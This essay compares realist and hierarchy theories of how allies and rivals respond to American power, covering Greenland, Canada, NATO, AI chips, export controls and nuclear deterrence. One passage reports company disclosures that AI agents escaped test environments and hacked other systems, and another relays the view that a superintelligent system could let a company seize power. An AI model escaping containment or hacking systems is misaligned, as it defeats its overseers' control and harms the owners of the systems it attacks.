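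Other scholars answered that states were balancing by gentler means. Robert Pape, the best-known advocate of this view, called it *soft balancing*, meaning the use of diplomacy, international institutions and law to restrain a dominant state without confronting it militarily. The standard example is the 2003 Iraq war. France, Germany and Russia opposed a UN resolution authorising the invasion, and Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops attack from Turkish soil, but the United States still invaded.

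Critics such as Keir Lieber and Gerard Alexander replied that this was ordinary diplomacy. Governments have always quarrelled over wars they dislike. The German chancellor had campaigned on the issue in 2002, and most Turks opposed the invasion. Such a government was balancing only if it acted because of American power in general and would have objected less if a weaker country had planned the same war. Pape's evidence does not show this. None of the three European opponents then built up its military or formed a new alliance against the United States.

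Layne proposes a more useful category, *leash-slipping*, in which a state builds up its own forces to gain an independent foreign policy, even though it does not fear an attack by the dominant state. Britain's 1947 decision to build its own bomb looks like an early case. Leash-slipping is easier to test for than soft balancing because it shows up in budgets and weapons. By that measure, there was little leash-slipping in Europe before 2014.

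### Low threat and accepted authority

Walt's emphasis on threats gives an obvious explanation for this. The United States was an ocean away from the other rich countries and wanted none of their land. Waltz himself quotes a European diplomat who said that Europeans could agree on American leadership but not on leadership by one of their own, and he comments that a dominant power is better at a distance than next door. Walt's argument explains why Germany did not arm against the Americans. It also fits the behaviour of Iran and North Korea, which had good reason to fear an American attack and worked hard on missiles and nuclear technology.

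G. John Ikenberry, another American political scientist, puts more weight on what Washington chose to do. He argues that after 1945 the United States practised "strategic restraint" by working through institutions that gave weaker states a voice and limited its own freedom. In his view, other states did not balance against it because they had less to fear and something to lose. Lake would add that allies accepted American authority in return for order. Denmark behaved much as Lake would expect, keeping a small army, relying on the Americans, and sending soldiers to Afghanistan and Iraq, where it had no immediate stake. More than forty Danes died in Afghanistan, one of the highest rates of any ally.

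Lake's account covers only states that accepted American authority, so it cannot explain why Russia and China did not form an alliance against the United States in the 1990s. It also has trouble explaining why France and Germany opposed the Iraq War in 2003, unless American authority never extended to ordering them into a war of choice. In *Indirect Rule*, Lake acknowledges that this kind of hierarchy breeds anti-Americanism, since Washington supports local groups whose policies others in the country may dislike.

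Before 2025 the United States was very strong, not very threatening to its allies, and fairly restrained towards them. Any of these conditions could explain why the allies did not balance against it, and separating the explanations required one condition to change while the others stayed the same. If the allies did not balance because of the American lead, harsher treatment should have made little difference. If the reason was low threat, they should have begun to balance as the threat grew. If they had accepted American authority because it was restrained, they should have complied less once the restraint ended, and objected that Washington had no right to make its demands.

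### China's rise

China's rise is the strongest evidence for Waltz. In 2000 he wrote that China would become a great power "even without trying very hard", provided it stayed united and competent, and he thought it could keep growing by 7 to 9 percent a year for another decade. It grew faster than that. At market exchange rates, its economy rose from about 6 percent of America's in 1991 to about 64 percent in 2024.

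| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Economy at market exchange rates, 2024 | $29 trillion | $19 trillion |
| Economy adjusted for local prices, 2024 | $29 trillion | $38 trillion |
| Military spending, 2024 (SIPRI) | $997 billion | $314 billion |
| Nuclear warheads in military stockpiles, early 2025 (SIPRI) | 3,700 | 600 |
| Aircraft carriers, end of 2025 | 11 | 3 |

The gap between American and Chinese military spending has narrowed quickly, from roughly fourteen to one in 2000 to about three to one. The real gap is smaller still, because a Chinese soldier or shipyard worker costs much less than an American one. When Waltz wrote in 2000, China had five to seven missiles that could reach almost any American target. By 2024 the Pentagon estimated that China had about 400 intercontinental missiles.

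Scholars disagree about whether this has ended unipolarity. Brooks and Wohlforth's *The Myth of Multipolarity* (2023) argues that only the nature of unipolarity has changed. In their view, people who see a multipolar world are confusing power with influence, and the United States still has no equal in military and economic resources. A reply published by the Cato Institute counters that American officials say they can no longer meet their commitments in Asia, Europe and the Middle East at the same time, and that they are trying hard to recruit India and Japan against China, which a state without a rival would hardly need to do. The reply is more convincing for East Asia, where China's forces are close to home, than for the rest of the world, where China has few bases.

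Whether China has restored a balance of power can change which view the record since 1991 supports. Suppose again that a supporter of Waltz gives a balance a 30 percent chance of returning in any decade and a sceptic gives it 5 percent. The probability that no balance would return in the three decades after 1991 is then 34 percent for the supporter and 86 percent for the sceptic, so that outcome would favour the sceptic by about two and a half to one. But if China restored a balance in the third decade, the probabilities are about 15 and 4.5 percent, which would favour Waltz by about three to one.

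Even then, the outcome may not have come about as the theory describes. China's growth began with the market reforms of 1978, when the world was still bipolar, and its leaders had many reasons for wanting to make the country rich. SIPRI estimates that China spends about 1.7 percent of its national income on its armed forces, half the American share. This is nothing like Stalin's crash programme to build an atomic bomb. Layne calls the Chinese approach "economic prebalancing", meaning that China first closes the economic and technological gap to avoid provoking the United States too soon. This may well be right, but a country that only wanted prosperity would have behaved in much the same way for years. China's build-up of missiles and warheads is better evidence of balancing, because it does nothing for prosperity.

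China's rise has not produced a coalition against the United States either. Several of China's neighbours have strengthened their ties with Washington. Australia agreed in 2021 to acquire nuclear-powered submarines with American and British help, and Japan decided in 2022 to raise its defence spending to 2 percent of national income. Structural realists who follow Walt can explain this easily, because China is nearer to these countries than America is.

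### Greenland

After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the United States treated its allies much more harshly. He put tariffs on most of them, called Canada's prime minister its "governor" and, as DW reports, repeatedly said that Canada would become the 51st American state. He also demanded Greenland, a self-governing territory of Denmark with about 57,000 people, and refused to rule out taking it by military or economic means.

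European governments were united at first, and in January 2026 several sent small groups of soldiers to Greenland for an exercise. Trump announced tariffs on eight countries in response, and the European Union discussed retaliating against €93 billion of American goods. Within days he dropped the tariffs and said he would not use force.

Negotiations followed, and on 18 September Trump announced a deal. He claimed it gave the United States "permanent control over security, and all other needs" in Greenland (CBS News, *Denmark and Greenland leaders cautiously optimistic*, 2026). Denmark and Greenland replied that they had ceded no sovereignty (The Irish Times, *Greenland and Denmark say US deal does not cede territory's sovereignty*, 2026). The three governments signed the deal in New York on 22 September. Greenland's parliament approved it on 3 November, and Denmark's did so unanimously on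 19 November (Jacobsen and Little, *Denmark ratifies Trump deal over Greenland*, 2026).

The agreement published by the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs supports the Danish position on sovereignty, which its preamble reaffirms. It allows the United States to expand its existing base at Pituffik, open defence areas at Narsarsuaq and Mestersvig, and propose more. If the parties cannot agree on the details within 90 days, the matter goes to deputy ministers and then to ministers.

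Percival's *Trump secures Greenland military deal* (2026) reports that the agreement also has no expiry date, gives Washington a say over sensitive foreign investments, and bars countries outside NATO from setting up military facilities without the consent of all three governments. If Greenland becomes independent, it must commit to staying in NATO. The Danish Arctic scholar Jon Rahbek-Clemmensen, interviewed in Klingert's *Arktis-ekspert om ny Grønlandsaftale* (2026), concludes that Greenlanders can no longer play several sides against one another and says that big states generally decide in international politics.

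On Lake's scale, this puts Greenland inside an American sphere of influence and gives the United States some authority over its economy. The rights resemble those in the Pacific Compacts, but Palau's voters approved theirs without any threat of annexation, whereas Denmark negotiated after months of threats. The Irish Times criticized the result in *Greenland deal a reward for US bullying* (2026). Such an agreement creates a legal right to command, but it is too early to know whether Greenlanders will come to see that right as legitimate.

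Denmark resisted some American demands much more firmly than others. It had allowed American bases in Greenland since a 1951 treaty and conceded more of them, but it refused to give up the island. Lake's idea of partial authority predicts this kind of split between orders a subordinate has long accepted and orders it thinks the dominant state has no right to give. It isn't a clean test, though, because Denmark would also have lost far more by giving up Greenland than by allowing another runway.

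### Carney's speech and Canada's conduct

The clearest statement of allied discontent is *Davos 2026*, an address that Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, gave on 20 January 2026. He declared a "rupture, not a transition" in the world order. He said American hegemony had helped provide open sea lanes, a stable financial system and collective security. Countries like Canada had prospered under it, so they had avoided mentioning that the strongest states exempted themselves from the rules when it suited them. "This bargain no longer works," he said. He urged middle powers to combine, because a country that negotiates alone with a dominant state ends up with "the performance of sovereignty while accepting subordination".

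The word "bargain" could have come from Lake, but Carney's main image conflicts with Lake's account. He took it from the Czech dissident Václav Havel, who described a greengrocer under communism who puts a slogan in his window every morning to avoid trouble, though he doesn't believe it. If Canada was the greengrocer, it had complied for the benefits and to avoid trouble, and had felt no great duty to obey. Carney may have been rewriting the past, since a politician who is leaving an arrangement has reason to say that he never quite believed in it.

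Carney also said that Canada was doubling its defence spending by the end of the decade, had joined SAFE, a European scheme for buying arms, and had signed twelve other trade and security deals in six months. It had just agreed a strategic partnership with China, under which it would admit up to 49,000 Chinese electric cars a year at a low tariff.

The limits appeared within the week. Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on Canadian goods if Canada made a trade deal with China, and Carney said he had no plans for a free-trade agreement with Beijing. About three quarters of Canada's exports went to the United States in 2024. Canada remains in NATO and still runs North American air defence jointly with the United States. Thorsten Benner, a German foreign-policy analyst, wrote in *The Carney Doctrine Needs a Dose of Realism* (Internationale Politik, 2026) that no other Western head of government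 had explained so well how middle powers could cope, but he thought the doctrine needed more realism and honesty.

### What allies bought and signed

At The Hague in June 2025, NATO's members agreed to spend 5 percent of national income on defence by 2035, with 3.5 percent for the armed forces and 1.5 percent for related needs such as ports and cyber defence. The old target was 2 percent, which only three members had met in 2014. Spain said it could do its share with 2.1 percent.

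The allies' new spending target is consistent with every theory. They may have been complying with Trump's demand for 5 percent, balancing against Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, or preparing to manage without American help because they could no longer be sure of it. The weapons they buy are better evidence of their motives, because a government that wants independence from the Americans should avoid weapons that need American parts and software.

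Europe's arms purchases show both continued dependence on the United States and efforts to reduce it. The United States supplied 64 percent of the arms that European NATO members imported in 2020–24, up from 52 percent in the previous five years, according to SIPRI. But SAFE, which offers €150 billion in loans, requires most of the value of each purchase to come from Europe and its close partners. In September 2025 Denmark chose a French-Italian air-defence system over the American Patriot, and a month later it announced that it would buy 16 more American F-35 fighters. Britain also ordered F-35s in 2025, to carry American nuclear bombs, and agreed that summer to coordinate its own nuclear forces with France's. Waltz wrote in 2000 that the world would begin to treat Europe as a major power if Britain and France merged their nuclear forces, but their agreement falls far short of that.

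The EU accepted a 15 percent American tariff on most of its exports in July 2025 and did not retaliate. In January 2026 it signed a trade agreement with Mercosur, a South American bloc, and concluded another with India.

So allies talked about a rupture but mostly hedged, giving Washington much of what it asked for while spending money to become less dependent on it. Structural realism predicts this of states that are too weak to resist and have just been frightened. The size of the American lead helps to explain why they gave way, and Walt's theory helps to explain why they began to arm in earnest only after Russia had attacked Ukraine. Lake's theory fares worse, because compliance did not fall sharply when American restraint ended, which suggests that allies had complied more out of dependence than duty. Lake could answer that they still want protection from Russia and cannot replace it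 quickly, since a new air force takes more than a decade to build. If they continue to arm after the Russian threat has eased and Washington has become friendlier, that would favour Waltz. If they go back to small armies and American protection, that would support Lake's account, but also Walt's.

### Rule by cliques

Both theories assume that Washington acts for the United States. Goddard and Newman (2025) question this in *Further Back to the Future*. They think the Trump administration is promoting a *neo-royalist* order, in which the main actors are cliques. A clique is a small network of family, loyalists and wealthy businessmen around a ruler who claims absolute authority. It wants tribute and high rank for itself, and it treats a few foreign rulers as equals and everyone else as inferiors, whatever their legal status.

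Goddard and Newman start from American threats against Canada and Denmark, which puzzle structural realists because a state competing with China and Russia needs allies. The United States also had little to gain militarily from owning Greenland, since it already had a base there and Denmark had repeatedly offered to let it do more. The threats did, however, put two governments in a submissive position. The pattern also doesn't fit Lake's account, in which the dominant state provides order in exchange for obedience, because in a neo-royalist order protection becomes a private favour and the ruler may create insecurity to increase demand for it.

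They cite Qatar's gift of an aircraft to the president and a $1.5 billion property development in Vietnam by his family's company. The development reportedly bypassed the usual permits while Vietnam and the United States were negotiating over tariffs. Some allies have adapted to this style. Canada invited King Charles to open its parliament in 2025, which Queen Elizabeth did only twice in her long reign, and he used his speech to affirm Canadian sovereignty.

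Waltz had an explanation for some of this. He wrote in 2000 that without a serious threat, a dominant power's policy becomes "sporadic and self-willed", driven by internal impulses. This fits the 1990s better than the present, because China now gives the United States a strong reason to look after its allies. If structural pressures mattered as much as Waltz thought, American policy should have become more careful as China grew.

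The Greenland agreement is hard to explain with neo-royalism, which would predict terms that enrich a clique in Washington. The agreement, which two parliaments approved, gave bases and legal rights to the American state, and it requires the United States to award base contracts to Greenlandic firms as far as possible. An ordinary great power worried about the Arctic might have wanted most of the same terms, although it could probably have got many of them by asking.

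Goddard and Newman do not predict that the neo-royalist order will win, and Newman's slides for *Global Governance in Times of International Order Transformation* (2025) describe it as one of several competing possibilities. The idea implies that tribute foreigners pay to a ruler and his family should stop, or go to someone else, when he leaves office. This can be tested when Trump's term ends in January 2029. American rights in Greenland, by contrast, will continue after that unless all the parties agree to change them.

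## How states respond to the American lead in AI

American companies make the strongest AI systems and own most of the computers that run them. Other governments therefore have to decide whether to build their own systems, buy from the Americans or the Chinese, or pool their money. Structural realists would expect China to build its own as fast as it can, and weaker states to limit their dependence on Washington as far as they can. Hierarchy theorists would expect the same of China, but they would expect states that accept American authority to rely on American AI without much worry and to follow American rules about it even when this costs them money.

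### The size of the lead

Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, gives figures for May 2025, when the United States had about 75 percent of the world's computing power in large clusters of AI chips and China had 15 percent. A newer count, from October 2026, appears in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. It uses customs records and finds that 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself. The methods differ, so the two counts don't show that China's share has fallen. Smuggling also makes the Chinese figure uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 that researchers use as a unit of computing power.)

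China is ahead on some of the other inputs, as Council on Foreign Relations' *AI’s Economic Winners* points out.

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI computing power added since 2022 | 72% of the world total | About 10% |
| Output of the main AI chip designer in 2026, in H100 equivalents | 23 million (Nvidia) | 880,000 (Huawei) |
| Private investment in AI, 2024 | $109 billion | $9.3 billion |
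| Top AI researchers, by where they work | 32% | 37% |
| Electricity generation | Half of China's | Twice America's |

The strongest public models in December 2026 are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4, all American. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In the spring of 2026, CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, estimated that China's DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind. In November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months.

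Other measures make the gap look tiny. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the gap had almost closed, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 percent. Both kinds of estimate can be right. If the leader scores 96 out of 100 on a test and its rival scores 93, the rival is about 3 percent behind, even if the leader needed eight months to get from 93 to 96. Harder tests show larger gaps. In July 2026, American and British government researchers tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model. It scored 32.2 percent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). CAISI cautions that Kimi K3's result is less certain than the others because it comes from a single benchmark with 41 tasks.

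A leader seven months ahead of its rival is about 1.5 times as capable if capability doubles every year, and about 11 times as capable if it doubles every two months.

The United States leads in AI but does not have decisive superiority. It can't use its lead to impose its will on China or Russia, which both have nuclear weapons, and China could catch up. What states are doing now can therefore show only how they respond early on, while they still have time to counter the lead.

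### China builds its own

China is responding with internal balancing. The Council on Foreign Relations cites an estimate that China's government spent $900 billion over the past decade on AI, quantum technology and biotechnology. Huawei, which designs China's leading AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. But Epoch AI estimates that these chips will provide less than 4 percent as much computing power as those Nvidia ships, because Nvidia will sell about four times as many and each is far more powerful. Huawei partly compensates by wiring more chips together. One of its systems links 384 chips, while a comparable Nvidia rack links 72.

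China has found it hard to make AI chips without foreign parts. A teardown of Huawei's best chip of 2025 found processors from a Taiwanese factory and memory from South Korea. High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy, is now the main shortage. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output might stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei had to use only Chinese-made memory.

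China's treatment of Nvidia is better evidence of balancing than its spending on a chip industry, which a country might also build if it only wanted to get rich from AI. In September 2025 China's internet regulator reportedly told large companies to stop ordering a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, although Chinese companies were short of computing power. The government was accepting slower progress in exchange for less dependence, as Waltz would expect.

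China also has many companies to rely on. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens in China. China's AI effort should therefore be harder to stop by sanctioning one company. But both theories predict that a rival would make such an effort, as they do for Stalin's bomb programme.

### What middle powers are doing

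Joint projects among middle powers come closest to external balancing, and the European Union has gone furthest with them. Its member states use a joint undertaking to buy supercomputers that no single member could afford, and some Europeans want to build AI models jointly, as several countries did with Airbus. However, the largest of these supercomputers, JUPITER in Germany, runs on about 24,000 Nvidia chips, so its users depend less on American cloud companies but just as much on American chips. No group of middle powers has yet produced a frontier model.

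Many more governments have joined the American side. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, an initiative to secure supplies of everything AI needs, from minerals and energy to chips. The think tank ITIF (2026) lists the first seven signatories as the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates came next (Hudson Institute, 2026), and India signed in February 2026. In June the European Commission announced that it had signed for the EU (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). By August there were 25 signatories.

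Countries that sign a declaration about supply chains don't give the United States a right to command them. A second declaration comes closer to requiring obedience because it concerns domestic law, committing governments to prefer growth over strict regulation of AI. Nearly three dozen countries had signed it by late June, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). But they may simply have agreed with it, since many governments want AI investment and few have strict rules to give up.

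The Emirates have made one of the closest deals with the United States. They were the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American programme of giant data centres, and are building one in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati AI company G42 had to sell its Chinese investments and remove Chinese equipment before American companies would work closely with it. The Emirates seem to have given up Chinese suppliers in exchange for better American ones, which is a market exchange, although the arrangement resembles an economic zone on Lake's scale. Chatham House describes the country as dependent on American technology but "a valued partner, not a vassal state".

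The signatories of Pax Silica allow a rough comparison between subordinate and unattached states. Japan, which has relied on American protection since the Second World War, and India, which has always refused alliances, both signed. If American authority made a large difference, the two should have behaved less alike, but this is a weak test because the declaration requires so little.

Most middle powers also hedge, usually under the name of *sovereign AI*. Chatham House defines this as a country's ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its national interests. Japan rents American computing power and uses American models, but it also funds Japanese-language models for government work. Britain's programme attracted promises of more than £14 billion in foreign investment, mostly from American companies, so it may give Britain more data centres without much more independence.

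Models with open weights make hedging easier. Anyone can download and run such a model without the developer's permission. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open models have been only about four months behind the best closed ones on average. A government with a copy and enough chips can keep using the model whatever Washington or Beijing decides. Hedging would become much harder if developers stopped releasing their weights or if the gap grew.

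### Two views of what they should do

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes four options for middle powers. They can specialise in something others need, align with the United States or China, share the work with other countries, or hedge by mixing suppliers. Each option has drawbacks. A country that aligns depends on its patron's continued willingness to supply it, while one that hedges may make every supplier suspicious. Chatham House regards Google's 2014 purchase of the British company DeepMind as a major strategic loss for Britain, and wants governments to be able to block such sales.

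In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) focus less on who owns the technology and argue that middle powers cannot win the race to build the best AI but could lead in using it. In their summary, published by the Foundation for American Innovation, they advise governments to secure lasting access to imported AI, reform their public services, and hold some bottleneck in the AI economy that will bring in money. They also warn against "waiting for a sovereign solution that never arrives".

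The two papers agree that no middle power can match the leaders, and both recommend finding a bottleneck. They disagree about how much to spend on independence. Chatham House thinks pooled projects can give their members real autonomy, even without a frontier model. Leicht and Ball fear that such projects will use up time and money that countries need to adopt AI. Their advice suits American exporters, and Ball has advised the White House on AI, but that doesn't make it wrong, since a country gains little from having the second-best model if its hospitals can't use it.

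Leicht's position is close to hedging. In *Import Imperatives*, he recommends buying frontier AI from several suppliers while keeping weaker models at home. In an interview with Tom Reed in June 2026, he saw promise in middle powers building a frontier model together but thought it probably wouldn't happen. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) similarly advises countries to keep enough capacity to have a choice without cutting valuable ties.

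How much choice middle powers have depends on how the United States and China treat AI. Leicht's *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that a middle power can buy from both if they treat AI like oil, but will have to pick a patron if they treat it like a weapon, because they will then share their best systems only with trusted partners. Waltz's theory implies that the more AI matters in war, the more the two countries will treat it as a weapon.

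All this advice is about access, leverage and ways out. None of these writers tells a government to follow Washington because it has a right to lead, and Chatham House advises even countries that align to keep a way out. Governments would think this way if they depended on the United States but felt little duty to it.

### Why the Dutch and Japanese restricted their exports

Export controls on chip-making equipment are a better test of American authority, because Washington asked two allies, the Netherlands and Japan, to give up profitable sales. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the most advanced chips. It also makes older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, and Japanese companies such as Nikon and Tokyo Electron sell other chip-making equipment. In October 2022 the United States stopped American companies from supplying China's advanced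 chip factories. This ban would have achieved much less if Dutch and Japanese companies had replaced the American suppliers.

The Dutch had already given way to American lobbying once. In 2018 they licensed ASML to send an EUV machine to China, but they let the licence lapse the next year. In November 2022 the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said that her country would make its own assessment rather than simply copy the new American rules. The American, Dutch and Japanese governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but did not publish it. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment that July, and the Netherlands began requiring them for its more advanced DUV machines in September.

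If the two governments had accepted an American right to decide the matter, they should have complied promptly and with little bargaining. The Dutch bargained for months and denied that they were following orders. In October 2023 the United States claimed control over exports of two older ASML models to certain Chinese factories, on the grounds that the machines contained American parts. In September 2024 the Dutch government put those models under its own licensing, so ASML still needed permission to ship them to China, but now from the Dutch government instead of from Washington. The Dutch would have had little reason to make this change if they had accepted Washington's right to give the order.

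A hierarchy theorist could answer that authority between states often works this way. MacDonald's account of informal authority allows for local officials who carry out a foreign power's policy under their own laws, as the Indian princes did, and it describes the result quite well. But governments that complied out of fear would also want to look independent, so the form of the rules can't show that they felt a duty to comply.

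The Dutch had reason to fear American export controls. ASML's EUV machines need a light source that the company makes in San Diego, and the United States claims legal control over many foreign goods made with American technology. In 2024 American officials were reportedly considering using that power much more widely. When they extended it in December, they exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had similar rules of their own. The exemption rewarded both countries for cooperating, but it also showed that Washington could apply the controls to them if they didn't.

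Both governments also partly shared the American aim. Japan has a territorial dispute with China and would be close to any war over Taiwan. The Dutch government said it wanted to keep its technology out of foreign weapons. But neither country introduced these limits until Washington asked, so their own worries were evidently not enough to make them act.

Complying with the American export controls also cost the Dutch less than it first seemed. Chinese companies rushed to buy the machines that the rules still allowed, and China's share of ASML's sales rose from about 14 percent in 2022 to 36 percent in 2024. When American officials also asked the Dutch to limit repairs to machines already in China, the prime minister, Dick Schoof, objected to the cost, replying that ASML's economic interests would count in the decision.

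American pressure best explains when the Dutch and Japanese adopted their controls, and the shared aim explains why they resisted only mildly. A sense of duty may have helped, but the record can be explained without it. If Washington dropped its demand and the two countries kept their controls, they must have wanted them for their own reasons; if they dropped them at once, they had been obeying out of fear or duty. A slightly similar change came in December 2025, when President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China a more powerful chip in return for a quarter of the proceeds. But American limits on chipmaking machines stayed in place, so the allies have not yet had to choose whether to keep theirs.

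Allies' cooperation in limiting sales of lithography machines matters a great deal to China. Epoch AI expects the limits to keep Chinese factories from getting beyond roughly the 5-nanometre generation of chips before the end of the decade, while Nvidia's suppliers move on to 1.6 nanometres. The American lead therefore depends partly on allies. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that Europe gets less bargaining power than it could from ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, because it has no coherent industrial policy for chips.

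### Whether companies have become the main actors

Private companies own the leading AI models, which could be a problem for any theory about states. Waltz knew that other actors existed, but he argued that a theory could still treat states as its units until non-state actors rivalled or surpassed the great powers, not just a few minor states.

AI companies are more powerful than many minor powers. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Segal notes that American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the US government put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. He warns that companies could cut a weaker state off from their models in a dispute over taxes or content. Companies also understand their systems better than regulators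 do, so a government may not know what a company in its own capital can do.

Unlike a great power, an AI company has no territory or army, and its data centres stand on land that some government controls. In late 2025 and early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk while American forces were still using its model Claude in operations in Iran. The government could punish the company but evidently found it hard to do without its product. That dependence gives the company bargaining power, but not the ability to defend itself against the state.

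Later events also suggest that AI companies do not rival the American state in power. On 29 September 2026, companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. (The administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence".) Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The word "voluntary" suggests that the government preferred to bargain rather than command, but companies as powerful as a great power would probably not let it set their deadlines.

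Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their makers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more. It plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters relayed on the 4th. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission's powers come from 27 states, though it is not a state itself. If Washington treats a fine on an American company as an attack on the United States, the dispute will soon become one between governments, as Waltz would predict.

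Segal writes that in China the Communist Party is clearly in command of the companies, even though their interests sometimes differ.

Waltz's condition is not met now, but it could be met quite suddenly. Segal thinks a company with superintelligence could launch cyberattacks or make new weapons to seize power. To prevent this, a government would have to notice and take control of the system first. If it did not, the units of the theory would have changed, and neither Waltz nor Lake wrote about a world in which a company was the strongest power.

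### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI while competing over it. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, Axios reported. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should stay under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements.

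The Associated Press's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) describes both countries as racing to build stronger models while expressing concern about the risks. This would not surprise structural realists. The Americans and Soviets set up a hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and kept building missiles. Rivals can cooperate when both fear the same accident and neither has to trust the other much. A channel for reporting incidents meets these conditions, because a government loses little by listening to a warning. A limit on training more powerful models would be much harder to agree on, since either side could gain by cheating and nobody could force it to stop.

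Hierarchy theorists would say much the same, because neither country accepts the other's authority. China came to the talks as an equal, despite being months behind in models and much further behind in chips. The commitments have not grown firmer as the technology has improved. After a meeting in Lima in November 2024, both governments said that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, Bessent's account was the only evidence of the broader promise about military decisions.

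## What each view predicts under decisive AI superiority

Chinese and Russian nuclear weapons keep the American lead in AI from being decisive. To gain decisive superiority, a state would need a way to prevent nuclear retaliation or limit the damage to a level it would accept. People disagree about whether such superiority is possible mostly because they disagree about whether AI could provide a way to do this.

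### Whether AI could cancel nuclear retaliation

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a lead in AI could give a state a military advantage "decisive even against nuclear deterrents" (quoted in Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*). He thought AI systems might take over AI research, which could turn a lead of a few months into the difference between roughly human-level systems and far superhuman ones. The leader could then use better sensors and targeting to shoot down missiles, and its robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

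*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of AI superiority. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could overwhelm its rivals with cyberweapons or drones, but they could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would no longer have to fear nuclear retaliation. New sensors might reveal the positions of missile submarines, AI might find every mobile launcher on land, or a missile shield might stop whatever survived a first strike. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) also argues that a large lead could be dangerous, and adds that a successful first strike could start and end a great-power war within hours.

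The political scientist James Fearon thinks AI is unlikely to make either a disarming strike or a reliable defence possible. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that a first strike depends on thousands of uncertain steps and that nobody can rehearse it. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and an attacker has an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each one. The attacker would destroy all 100 only 37 percent of the time. With a 99.9 percent chance per launcher, it would succeed about 90 percent of the time, but the defender could add launchers and decoys. The attacker also could not be sure that the true figure was 99.9 percent rather than 99.

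A defence would have to stop more than missiles. Fearon suggests that a frightened nuclear power could smuggle small bombs into its enemy's country and hide them there, using the same routes that smugglers use to move huge quantities of drugs. He also passes on a colleague's idea of keeping missile submarines in Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy submarine hunters could not follow. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

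Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who wrote about the question for Foreign Affairs, described the practical obstacles to preventing nuclear retaliation in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. Radar hardly works under water, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they have collided with one another. A defender can play recordings of a submarine through an underwater speaker to mislead the hunters, and a single missed submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. Killing an enemy's leaders might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if Britain seems to have been destroyed. Winter-Levy and Lalwani also doubt that a president would risk the country by trusting an untested system to have found every Chinese weapon.

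*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites forthcoming work in which Coates likewise concludes that having powerful AI would probably not by itself give a country decisive superiority. The country would have to reduce the harm it expected from retaliation below a disastrous level, and too many technical conditions would have to hold at once.

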